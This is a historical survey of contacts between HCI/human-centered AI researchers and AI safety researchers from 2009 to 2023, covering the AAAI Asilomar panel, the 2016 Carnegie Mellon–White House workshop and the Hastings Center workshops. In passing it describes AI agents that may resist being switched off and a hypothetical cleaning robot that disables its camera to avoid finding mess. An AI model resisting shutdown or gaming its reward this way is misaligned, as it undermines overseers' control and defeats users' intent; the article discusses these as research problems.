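# Meetings between human-centered AI and AI safety researchers before 2024

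## The two research communities, and how to judge a meeting between them

Between 2009 and 2023, researchers who study how people use and work with artificial intelligence (AI) met several times with researchers who worry that people could lose control of it. They met on an expert panel, at workshops that the White House and a bioethics institute organized, in the Partnership on AI (a body with members from companies, universities and civil society) and in an ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE. Laboratories at the University of California, Berkeley and at the AI company DeepMind also paired AI agents with human partners in experiments. These contacts produced little shared vocabulary or joint research. Whether "little" is a fair judgment depends on who took part and on what a meeting between two fields can reasonably produce.

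### What each community studies

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the field that studies how people use computers and how to design systems around them. A standard definition comes from SIGCHI, the field's group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and dates from 1992. The University of Glasgow's *What's HCI?* reproduces it as covering the design, evaluation and implementation of interactive systems and "the major phenomena surrounding them". That last phrase makes the definition broad. ACM's *HCI*, the field's entry in a 2013 computer science curriculum, lists psychology, ergonomics, product design and anthropology among the traditions the field draws on.

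Human-centered AI is the movement to design AI around users' needs, control and abilities, and it grew largely out of HCI. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) introduced a scheme that a recent overview, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), still uses to explain the approach. Engineers had long ranked automation on one scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human". Each step up that scale takes some control away from the person. Shneiderman replaced it with two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and argued that designers should often aim high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and still lets the surgeon make a finer cut. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that an automatic flight-control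 system could not fail, left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

People in the movement don't all mean the same thing by "human-centered AI". Capel and Brereton (2023) reviewed the papers that use the term or a close variant, found considerable ambiguity about what designing or evaluating such a system means, and called for more collaboration between AI and HCI researchers.

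AI safety here means research on preventing serious AI accidents and loss of control over AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when people give a machine learning system the wrong objective, take too little care over how it learns, or make some other error in building it. AI alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what people intend or value. Definitions of alignment vary and some are incompatible, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) partly blames this confusion for poor collaboration across fields.

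Human-AI collaboration, a term that belongs to neither community alone, means people and AI systems working together on one task, and also the study of how well they do it. Even human-centered researchers disagree about the word. Many use it freely, but Shneiderman wants designers to drop it. "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", he wrote. He thinks the metaphor leads designers away from what computers do well and blurs human responsibility.

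### An assistant that misreads its user

Both communities could consider an assistant that misjudges what its user wants to be their problem. Of the two versions discussed here, the HCI one is older. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, listed "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the main faults of software agents. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the system may take the next step. His test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened in Microsoft Outlook and offered to put a meeting in the calendar.

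LookOut rested on a small piece of decision theory. A text classifier, which Horvitz first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar, estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. Let *B* be the gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, when the user does want help, and *C* the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting is worth more than waiting when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which puts the threshold at

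*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 75% sure. Horvitz added a middle option for uncertain cases, in which LookOut asked the user first. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar to a suitable week and let the user do the rest. A user who did not want help could answer "go away".

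Twenty years later, Amershi, Weld and colleagues published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), which is now a fairly typical HCI paper on AI. They collected 168 candidate pieces of design advice from industry, the press and research papers, grouped them into 35 concepts and cut those to 20 guidelines. Eleven team members tested these on 13 products and features, and the team then reduced the list to 18. Next, 49 design practitioners looked for cases where 20 popular products followed or broke the guidelines. The evidence throughout is people's judgment of existing products. Under Guideline 10, a system should ask the user, or do less, when it is uncertain about the user's goal. One participant's example was an autocomplete feature that offers three or four suggestions instead of filling in one. By the team's count, eight of the 18 guidelines correspond to Horvitz's principles.

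A typical safety paper has no such participants. Amodei and colleagues reasoned about a fictional cleaning robot. Its designers reward it for cleaning, so it may knock over a vase to finish faster, or switch off its camera so that it finds no mess to clean. Knocking over the vase is a side effect, an unwanted change that an AI makes to its surroundings while doing its task. Amodei and colleagues proposed remedies and looked for ways each could fail. One remedy was to subtract points for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but a robot trained this way would also resist changes that people make to the room.

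Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) came closer to Horvitz's problem in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They asked, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They proposed training one model on the user's feedback until it predicts what the user approves of, and then training an agent to score well by that model. They stated that this approach depends on two assumptions: that a system can learn intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

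Horvitz and the DeepMind team both treated the user's goal as something hidden that the machine has to infer. They differed on what happens when the inference is wrong. Horvitz's sixth principle is that users should be able to start and stop the service easily, which assumes that the service will stop when told to. Leike and colleagues counted "off-switch problems" among those that alignment must solve, since an agent may have an incentive to prevent anyone from turning it off, and a better-placed dismiss button would not fix that. HCI researchers could just as fairly object that Leike and colleagues left open how the user communicates with the agent, "to retain flexibility", when that is a large part of what HCI studies. Leike and colleagues also assumed a single user and set aside whose preferences should count. Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist who has worked near both fields,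 compared HCI's potential contribution to that of a consulting statistician who tells a client to collect different data altogether, which may be the right advice but is rarely what the client wanted.

### Who counts as the human-centered side

HCI researchers were often missing from these meetings, and people from two neighboring fields took their place. One field was human factors, the study of how people operate machines such as aircraft and industrial plants. It overlaps with HCI, and Shneiderman's case against the single scale of automation draws on its literature. But human factors researchers usually study trained operators in dangerous settings, while the guidelines study covered products such as music recommenders and activity trackers. The other field was AI research on teamwork. Its researchers work out how agents can coordinate with one another or with people, and they can do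 this without test users.

Attendance by "the human-centered side" therefore has to be checked name by name, and being listed as a panelist does not prove that someone attended a meeting. In 2008 and 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI lists 25 panelists, including Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus, both known for work on teamwork and collaboration. Neither is among the 19 people named in the caption to the group photograph from the panel's February 2009 meeting. They may have missed only the photograph, but the record does not show that they took part in the meeting.

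Eric Horvitz poses the reverse problem. He wrote the mixed-initiative principles, co-chaired the AAAI panel, spoke at a 2016 workshop on safety and control, and is the last author of the 2019 guidelines. A tally of meetings with an HCI contributor present would count both the panel and the workshop, but the contributor each time would be Horvitz, who was also president of AAAI. Some other careers also blur the boundary. Leike and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Etzioni and Weld among early informal treatments of the alignment problem. Oren Etzioni sat on the AAAI panel, and Dan Weld is the second author of the guidelines.

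The safety side needs the same check. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes the panelists as leading AI researchers, but such a panel could have loss of control on its agenda without including any specialist in it. By 2016 there were specialists to invite, and the program in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) includes Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies.

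### The forums and the three tests

The table gives the forums in rough order of date. It leaves out the laboratories, where the contact took the form of experiments.

| Year | Forum and organizer | Who came | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures (AAAI) | 25 AI researchers, including some who study teamwork or interfaces | Interim report, August 2009 |
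| 2016 | Workshop on Safety and Control for AI (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University) | Speakers from universities, companies, government and the Future of Life Institute | Recorded talks; a White House report after a series of five public workshops |
| From 2016 | Partnership on AI | Companies, universities and civil society groups | Charter and publications |
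| From 2016 | IEEE ethics initiative | Volunteers from engineering and other fields | Ethics guidance for designers |
| Late 2010s | Workshops on AI safety and ethics (The Hastings Center) | Experts from several fields | Final report with recommendations |

Three tests apply to every forum. Did it produce terms that both communities then used in the same way? Did it produce a research agenda that people from both communities signed? Did people from both communities later write papers together?

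Two papers can use the same word without meeting the test of shared terms. Amershi and colleagues wrote in their guidelines that personalization may delight people when it is "aligned with users' preferences", a few months after Leike and colleagues had put "agent alignment" in a title. The guidelines use the word in its ordinary sense, while the DeepMind paper uses it to name a formally stated research problem. A search for "aligned" would find both papers, but that would not show contact between the two communities.

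Signatures on the agenda matter because the people who attend a meeting often don't write the report on it. A subcommittee of the White House's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) developed the report that followed the 2016 workshops. The Hastings Center listed participants in an appendix to its final report, but being listed is a weaker sign of agreement than signing. A signed agenda is still reasonable to ask for. HCI International's *Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (2023) records how Shneiderman and others turned open sessions at two annual conferences, a closed meeting and a workshop into a published agenda for human-centered AI in about two years. That work took place mostly within one community, which is easier than working across two.

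Joint papers are the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but they still have to be traced to the meeting, since the coauthors may have known each other for years. Counting them also misses cases where one community borrows from the other without collaborating. Hullman pointed out that machine learning researchers often design their own ways of collecting human judgments, and that doing so without an HCI partner may well be more efficient. None of the three tests covers institutions that began at a forum. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that long-running study back to the AAAI panel, so it would be odd to call the panel unproductive because nobody co-wrote a paper.

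The records also differ in what they can prove. An announcement shows only what was planned. Six days before the event, for example, Spice (2016) announced in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* that 17 technical experts would take part. An attendance list proves that people were present, but not that they spoke to each other. A program shows who was given time to speak. A meeting report contains what its drafters thought worth keeping, so it may understate a disagreement or omit a minority view. A charter states what an organization's founders meant to do. A controlled experiment can show one community using the other's methods, and its published procedure is better evidence of this than any statement of goodwill.

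Citations show that a writer knew of a work, or at least of its title. *Enabling Human-Centered AI* (2023), a magazine article whose subtitle includes the phrase "shared journey" to describe the AI and HCI communities, cites 11 works, none of them an alignment paper. The closest is a 2014 article on interactive machine learning that W. B. Knox co-wrote, and Leike and colleagues also cite Knox, for earlier work on training agents from human feedback. Eleven references are far too few to judge two fields by, but they show why anyone counting citations has to check authors as well as titles. Interviews can uncover things that no document records, such as a corridor conversation that changed somebody's research plans, but they rely on what people remember years afterwards.

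## Reports from two expert meetings, 2009 and 2016

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, as president of AAAI, commissioned its panel on the long-term future of AI and assigned it subjects from both communities. AAAI asked the panelists to respond to the worry that people could lose control of intelligent machines, and to consider how relationships between people and computers would change. The panel split into three subgroups, and different subgroups took up the two subjects.

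### The three subgroups of the AAAI panel

After months of discussion by email and telephone, the panel met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, and Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, liked the association. But they wrote in their interim report for AAAI that the biologists had to deal urgently with a new ability to modify genes, during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers were, if anything, disappointed by how slowly their field was moving.

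David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago chaired the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Its members reviewed writing about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves, and about rules for the behavior of autonomous machines. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Even so, the panelists broadly agreed that more research on verifying how complex systems might behave would be valuable for minimizing unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that researchers could study how likely one was.

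The subgroup on shorter-term challenges, led by Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California, discussed human-AI collaboration, privacy and the criminal use of AI. Its members wanted computers that could complement people on a joint task, explain their own reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and support "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control".

The third subgroup, led by David Waltz of Columbia University, covered ethics and law. It considered who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly and unforeseen, and how people might respond to machines that seem to care about them. Its members wanted to bring in "ethicists, psychologists, and legal scholars" for this work. They did not mention HCI researchers, who had been studying people's reactions to lifelike machines since the 1990s.

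The study treated taking over from an automated system as a short-term topic and being unable to take over as a long-term one. Dividing the work by time horizon was reasonable for a one-year study by volunteers, but it meant that nobody was assigned to ask whether a good method for handing control back to a person would still work on a machine far more capable than those of 2009.

Some panelists could have made the connection. At least five of the 25 had worked on teamwork among agents or between agents and people. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus had developed a formal theory of what agents must believe and intend to carry out a plan together. Tambe had built software agents that had to decide when to leave a decision to a person. Manuela Veloso and Peter Stone were known for teams of soccer-playing robots, and Stone's doctoral student W. B. Knox was then training agents from human feedback.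 Grosz, Kraus and Stone are missing from the Asilomar photograph. Another panelist, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, co-wrote a paper that RankDBLP lists for the 2009 conference on intelligent user interfaces. But all of them were AI researchers, and nobody on the list was there to represent HCI.

### What participants told other people

The interim report presents a panel in broad agreement, but accounts from participants show more variety. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that computers could surpass human thinking within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. Fortnow published the conversation in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), adding that he thought computers would never do so. The report's phrase "overall skepticism" allows for some dissent but gives little indication that it came from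 the person who led the discussion.

The panel presented its findings on July 15, 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the notice for the session, names Tambe and Waltz among the speakers but not McAllester, who may have been unable to come. Campbell (2009), in *Smart machines*, a report for New Scientist, wrote that the panelists all thought human-level AI was possible in principle, and that their estimates of when it would arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. "Perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries", Dietterich said. By "the singularity" he meant a runaway process of machines building better machines.

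The meeting changed the mind of at least one participant, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, though on another subject. He told The New York Times (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009) that he had arrived very optimistic about AI. He left wanting to be more outspoken, in particular about "the vast amounts of data collected about our personal lives". In the same article, Horvitz compared the excitement over superintelligent machines to religious belief in the Rapture, but thought computer scientists had to respond to it.

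Selman later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings about risk had come from outside AI and that the panelists found them too alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. His account fits the panel's membership, which included no staff from the organizations that already worked full time on loss of control in 2009, such as the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, a reply by a critic outside the panel, granted that intelligent machines would serve humans, "but not necessarily all humans".

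### A workshop on AI and HCI in the same week

On July 13, two days before the briefing, IJCAI hosted a Workshop on Intelligence and Interaction, which did bring AI and HCI researchers together. Horvitz organized it with James Fogarty of the University of Washington and two colleagues from Microsoft Research. The organizers complained of a "separation of concerns" between the fields. They said that AI researchers trying to automate a task overlooked ways of involving people more deeply. HCI researchers, they said, treated AI methods as black boxes and sometimes gave up on a promising application after a shallow attempt at the machine learning it needed.

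The workshop had two themes, using interaction to improve machine learning and using machine learning to improve interaction. The program IJCAI published lists two keynotes and eight papers. Dan Olsen, an HCI researcher at Brigham Young University, spoke on interactive machine learning. Dan Weld had co-written an early paper on alignment, but his keynote was about extracting knowledge from Wikipedia and the web. The papers' topics included how a system should ask its users for input, how to learn from noisy data with a person's help, and how to support flavor-sampling trials. Judging by their titles, none of the papers was about losing control of AI.

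HCI researchers were discussing the same divide at their own conference that year. In *Usable intelligent interactive systems*, Spaulding, Gajos and colleagues (2009) announced a meeting there on "the apparent gap between HCI and AI communities". So in 2009 people in both fields were organizing to close a gap, but the gap they had in mind was about building usable products. The workshop shows what inviting HCI researchers could achieve, but the panel on long-term futures, led by the same man, did not invite them.

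### The One Hundred Year Study

The panel's clearest result was a study of AI's effects on people and society, planned to last a hundred years. Horvitz proposed it early in 2014, Stanford University agreed to host it, and it launched that December. Horvitz listed 18 topics in the memo that set out the study's scope, and he again gave collaboration with machines, safety and autonomy, and loss of control separate headings.

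This time the topics of collaboration and safety overlapped. Under collaboration, Horvitz cited China Airlines flight 006, on which a Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet in 1985 after its captain took over from the autopilot. He treated this literal loss of control as a failure of handover. Under safety, he asked whether systems could recognize when they do not know enough to act and turn to people for help, much as his own LookOut system did when it was unsure. At IJCAI in 2015, Grosz, the first chair of the study's standing committee, presented the project, which Horvitz had designed. In her slides, she described combining human and computer skills as "fundamentally much harder" than coordinating teams of computers, and called for cross-disciplinary work and sophisticated experiments. Four of the committee's seven members, including Grosz and Horvitz, had been on the AAAI panel.

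The first report, in September 2016, followed up only one side of this. Grosz and Stone (2018) explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that the report's 17 authors had concentrated on specialized AI in North American cities. The report's authors saw the field moving toward systems that "collaborate effectively with people". Grosz and Stone wrote that AI with general abilities "remains science fiction". They admitted that a compressed schedule had left the group with a narrower mix of fields than they would have liked. Five of the 17, including Stone, had been on the 2009 panel.

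Loss of control came up again at IJCAI in 2013, in a 90-minute panel whose speakers included Sebastian Thrun, another member of the 2009 group. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013) recalled an "intense but cordial" discussion of whether humanity ever really faces existential threats.

The 2009 panel does poorly on the three tests. Its interim report uses "human control" in the passage on collaboration and "loss of control" in the passage on the far future, but does not connect them. Only the two chairs signed it, and AAAI's page on the panel still has no later report. The panelists who went on to write together in 2016 were all AI researchers. But the panel had no safety specialists and no one representing HCI, so it could not have passed these tests however well it went. The One Hundred Year Study counts in its favor, as does AAAI's decision to put loss of control on its agenda when most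 of its members thought the idea far-fetched.

### Carnegie Mellon and the White House, June 2016

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced four public workshops on AI (The Kurzweil Library, *White House to study benefits and risks of AI*, 2016), though the White House's own report later counted five. The Seattle workshop was to cover law and governance, the Washington workshop social good, and the Pittsburgh workshop safety and control, with a fourth on economics. Horvitz went to two of them. Robohub announced him as a keynote speaker on social good, and three weeks later he spoke in Pittsburgh. His list of talks in *AI, Responsibility, and Society* includes "AI in Support of People & Society" and "Safety & AI". Because the two topics had separate workshops, anyone interested in how AI could help people had good reason to go to Washington and skip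 Pittsburgh.

Carnegie Mellon's organizers did see users as part of the safety problem. They attributed the difficulty partly to "the richness of their interactions with their human users", and Spice gave the example of a car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night that needs to get its driver's attention and hand over control. Human factors researchers had studied such handovers for decades. Yet Carnegie Mellon's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which uses the same construction zone but leaves out the driver, asked how to bring together the communities working on AI, its applications, and assurance (checking that a system does what it should), but not HCI. In Carnegie Mellon's outline of four sets of issues, "human-AI interaction" is part of one suggested topic in the first set. The other three sets are algorithms, mathematical models and safety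 engineering.

The program from Carnegie Mellon University lists two workshops: a technical meeting on Monday, June 27, and the public event with OSTP on Tuesday. Horvitz, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, all spoke on Monday. Tuesday's 17 speakers, in four sessions, came from universities, companies and agencies, and none represented an organization devoted to long-term risk. Four people listed for the two days had been on the AAAI panel: Horvitz, Mitchell, Dietterich and Veloso.

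No one there was known mainly for HCI either, though some speakers had done work close to it. Veloso had built office robots that ask passers-by for help when they get stuck. Michael Littman of Brown University had co-written a 2014 paper for the main HCI conference on letting ordinary people program their smart homes. The program lists sessions and names but not talk titles, so it is unclear from the program whether they discussed this work.

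### One attendee's notes

An attendee sympathetic to worries about long-term risk later published notes that cover some of what the program leaves out. The writer selected points that bear on controlling advanced AI, and acknowledged that the notes therefore make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seem to have come up more often than it did. The writer talked to about a dozen people from outside the organizations that work on existential risk, out of an audience of 70 to 100.

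According to the notes, most people at the workshop did not consider long-term loss of control a serious issue. They talked about verifying systems such as self-driving cars and medical software. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon worried that in the next year or two a single accident could frighten the public into stopping research that would save many lives. Horvitz raised superintelligence, to some amusement, and argued that scientists would have to engage with the experts who worried about it. He did not say whether he shared their concern.

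Mallah spoke about how difficult it is to specify what people value and how a small error in an AI's values could lead to very bad results. The audience listened politely but asked him no questions in the discussion afterward. Amodei had published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* days earlier and mostly summarized it. He described long-term concerns as extreme versions of the risk of accidents, thought it was too early to work on them directly, and recommended starting with current systems. His framing let people who disagreed about the far future work on the same problems. The writer of the notes observed that mainstream AI researchers were receiving the paper better than similar earlier work from MIRI.

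The writer also reported that the skeptics seemed unfamiliar with the arguments about control. When questioned later, the writer conceded never having asked them directly and said some may have read the research and kept quiet. The notes are therefore decent evidence of the mood in the room, but they don't reliably show what people knew.

The notes contain very little about users and operators. John Launchbury of the defense research agency DARPA wanted AI that could explain its decisions, and Jason Matheny of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, wanted systems that people could audit. The other mentions of people are mostly about a public that might panic. However, the notes barely cover several Tuesday speakers, and a talk about drivers or pilots was the sort of thing the note-taker would have left out. The recordings would be better evidence on this point than either the program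 or the notes.

### The White House report and the replies to it

The official report came out in October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quotes it at length and calls the result "very promising", a warmer reaction than the attendee had to the workshop. The government's committee concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. It still recommended research on longer-term capabilities, and the report discusses the problems described in Amodei's paper.

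The committee contrasted the possibility that people lose control of AI with "a more positive view", in which AI systems become "helpers, assistants, trainers, and teammates of humans". This treats human-AI teamwork as the alternative to losing control. An HCI researcher could have pointed out that people also lose control when they work in teams with machines, as the captain of flight 006 did, and that experiments can measure whether a person can still supervise a fast and capable teammate.

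Two of the replies to OSTP's request for public comment, which MIRI also reproduced, come closer to a shared problem. AAAI warned that AI systems could make decisions faster and on a broader scale than people can monitor, and suggested that the government consider limiting their speed in some settings to preserve human oversight. Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, wanted research on "interruptibility", meaning ways to keep an algorithm from resisting human interference that would lower its reward. To stop a machine reliably, people need both enough time to notice a problem and a stop button that works even if the machine has a reason to resist it. The two groups replied separately, and AAAI also wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence that Bostrom had described in his book.

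The 2016 workshop fails the same three tests, for a different reason. Safety specialists attended this time, but only AI researchers with an interest in people represented the human-centered side. A government committee wrote the resulting agenda, and neither the program nor the notes lead to a paper co-written by a safety specialist and an HCI researcher. The workshop did give safety specialists a hearing among mainstream AI researchers and officials, which they had not had at Asilomar.

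Later American workshops gave more attention to users. The National Academies (2024) held a workshop on managing AI risks, co-chaired by Ben Shneiderman, that covered human oversight of AI systems. In February 2025, researchers funded by the National Science Foundation to work on safe learning systems met with a wider group at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the organizers included the wider group because safety is harder to define, and depends more on context, when a person uses a chatbot or a doctor receives a treatment recommendation.

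## The Hastings Center workshops on AI safety and ethics

Three workshops at The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in Garrison, New York, were meant to introduce separate fields to each other, unlike the 2009 panel and the 2016 workshop. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University and an adviser to the center, came up with the idea after noticing who was absent from a conference in Puerto Rico.

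### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute held the conference in San Juan from January 2 to 5, 2015. It invited no journalists, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on AI and the economy, how and when people might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Unlike at Asilomar, people who took loss of control seriously were prominent among the speakers, who included Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

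In *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, the final report on the workshops, Wallach, Gomes and colleagues write that Wallach was "struck by the paucity of participants" from several fields that also study safe machines. Two of these fields were resilience engineering, the study of how organizations and machines keep working safely when something unexpected happens, and joint cognitive systems, an approach in human factors research that treats person and machine as one working unit. Researchers in these fields know that people who watch a reliable machine for hours lose attention and practice, so they are least ready to take over when it fails. They also know that a machine that handles problems without signaling them until it reaches its limits gives its supervisor little warning, so they study the handover as well as the person and the machine. Wallach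 and colleagues concluded that the organizers either knew little about such work or did not consider it a high priority.

The participants' biographies support Wallach's account. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes 75, from Ajay Agrawal's to Adrian Weller's, and none mentions resilience engineering, joint cognitive systems or human factors. The closest to HCI is that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who had worked on wearable computing and "natural user interfaces". Eric Horvitz was on the scientific organizing committee, but he has no biography among the 75 and is not named in the group photograph's caption, so he may have helped plan the conference without attending.

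Yet the conference's research agenda included the subject those fields study. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) drew on attendees' suggestions, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the priorities. Russell and colleagues divided the computer science of robust AI into verification, validity, security and control, and summed up control as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Under control, they asked for research on passing control between an automated vehicle and a person, and on dividing tasks within human-computer teams. However, they named economics, law, philosophy, computer security, formal methods and branches of AI as the disciplines the work would need, and left out human factors. They also listed human-computer teams as a short-term priority, much as the AAAI panel had listed handovers.

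### The grant and the dates

At the conference, Musk committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. Wallach discussed an idea with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and they applied for some of the money with Bart Selman. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, joined as the fourth co-chair. They planned to hold three two-day workshops, each with 20 to 25 people from fields whose members rarely met.

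The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines*, lists the amount as $180,000. In it, the applicants promised that participants would "develop collaborative strategies and research projects" and outline a comprehensive plan for beneficial autonomous systems. The organizers would also publish a special report, an issue of a scholarly journal and a short article in a science or engineering journal, and hold two public symposia.

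In the introduction to the final report, Wallach and colleagues date the start of the workshops to the fall of 2015, but Russell's essay in the same volume puts the first workshop in April 2016. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the workshops, gives the exact dates as April 24 to 26, 2016, and the attendance as 25. The project probably started in the fall of 2015. The second workshop ran from October 30 to November 1, 2016, if it kept to the schedule in Kumar's profile, which elsewhere describes it as over. The third took place in the spring of 2018. Wallach had planned it for April of that year, according to *Silo-Busting* (2016), his slides for a Future of Life Institute conference. The slides are dated January 5, 2016, but the conference was in January 2017. Altogether, the participants met for about six days over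 two years, with a gap of some 18 months before the last two days.

### Who took part

The appendix to the final report lists 50 participants. The table sorts them by the main position given there, though several could fit in more than one row.

| Field | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI, computer science and robotics | 25 | Stuart Russell; Yann LeCun of Facebook; Nate Soares of MIRI |
| Policy, standards and funding | 10 | John Havens of the IEEE; Daniel Dewey of the Open Philanthropy Project |
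| Philosophy and ethics | 6 | Wendell Wallach; Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University |
| The Hastings Center's own staff and advisers | 3 | David Roscoe |
| Law | 2 | Gary Marchant; Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto |
| Psychology | 2 | Daniel Kahneman of Princeton University; Gary Marcus of New York University |
| Human factors | 2 | Missy Cummings of Duke University; David Woods of Ohio State University |
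| HCI | 0 | |

The two human factors researchers were well chosen. Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, ran a laboratory on how people work with autonomous machines. Woods had helped to found both resilience engineering and the study of joint cognitive systems, so Wallach had brought in a leading figure in the fields he had found missing in Puerto Rico. But the appendix does not show who came to which workshop, and Cummings and Woods may never have attended the same one. The three workshops, of at most 25 people each, had at most 75 places, so at least half of the 50 participants must have come only once. Woods was probably at the first workshop, because Kumar mentions resilience engineering among the viewpoints there.

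A few of the AI researchers worked in areas close to HCI. Anca Dragan of Berkeley studied how robots and people interact, Tom Gruber of Apple had co-founded the company that made Siri, and Dan Weld would soon help write the 2019 guidelines. But none of them held a post in HCI, and the omission looks deliberate. Wallach's slides list 18 fields that the project wanted to connect. They include social robotics, affective computing (the study of machines that recognize or express emotion) and deontic logic (the logic of duty and permission), but not HCI.

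### From many fields to value alignment

In his slides, Wallach summed up the first workshop in one word, "exposure". Participants explained their work to people who had never heard of it, and Wallach hoped they would see that "they weren't all reinventing the wheel". Progress was slow. Wallach and colleagues wrote that each field could share only its key ideas, and that people without technical training could follow the technical problems only so far. The organizers set aside autonomous weapons, unemployment and strictly legal questions, which other groups were already discussing.

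The second workshop focused on two ways to make machines respect human values. Many AI researchers favored value alignment, which in these discussions usually meant having a machine learn values by watching people. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program infers a person's goals from what they do. Researchers in machine ethics wanted to give the machine some ability to reason about right and wrong, using rules, learning or both. They had been working on this for about a decade, but few AI researchers knew about their work.

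Vallor described their disagreement in an essay for the final report. Ethicists doubted that justice or dignity could be reduced to preferences for a machine to optimize. People require seat belts but don't lock adults in padded rooms to keep them safe, and no fixed rule determines when safety should override freedom. The ethicists also asked whose behavior the machine should watch, since much of what people do is neither safe nor ethical. And a machine that copied good behavior without understanding the reasons for it could not explain or answer for its actions, or settle a conflict with someone else.

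Supporters of value alignment replied that a machine's tendency to misread what people want was the problem they were trying to solve. They added that a machine that could reason about ethics might also revise its ethics in a direction people would not like. Vallor, herself a philosopher, granted that systems built on rules are brittle because nobody can list all the exceptions beforehand. A rule against lying, for example, needs an exception for the murderer who asks where the victim is. Russell, in his essay, questioned whether moral reasoning in a machine has any value of its own. A person who gives a dollar to a homeless mother after careful thought may deserve more credit than one who does so by reflex, but he thought that if both were machines with no inner experience, only the consequences would matter.

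Wallach told Kumar that the tension was between people who thought the problem was "imminently solvable" and people who were "deeply skeptical about solving the problem at all". He thought that philosophers and social scientists overstated the difficulties and computer scientists understated them. The workshops did not resolve this tension. Vallor reported that participants agreed the two approaches could continue separately and borrow from each other, for instance by adding learned behavior to a system of rules. In one workshop, Russell asked participants whether they would want work on controlling superintelligence to begin now if it had a 10% chance of arriving within 50 years. They then agreed that it was likely enough to take seriously.

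In this dispute the two fields engaged with each other, which was better than the polite silence that met Richard Mallah in Pittsburgh. But they were arguing about what to build into the machine. Woods and Cummings had spent their careers on what a person supervising a machine can see, understand and do in time. That question remains even for a machine with good values, if someone has to supervise it. Vallor's point that people settle moral conflicts by talking to each other came close to raising it.

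### What the report says about people working with machines

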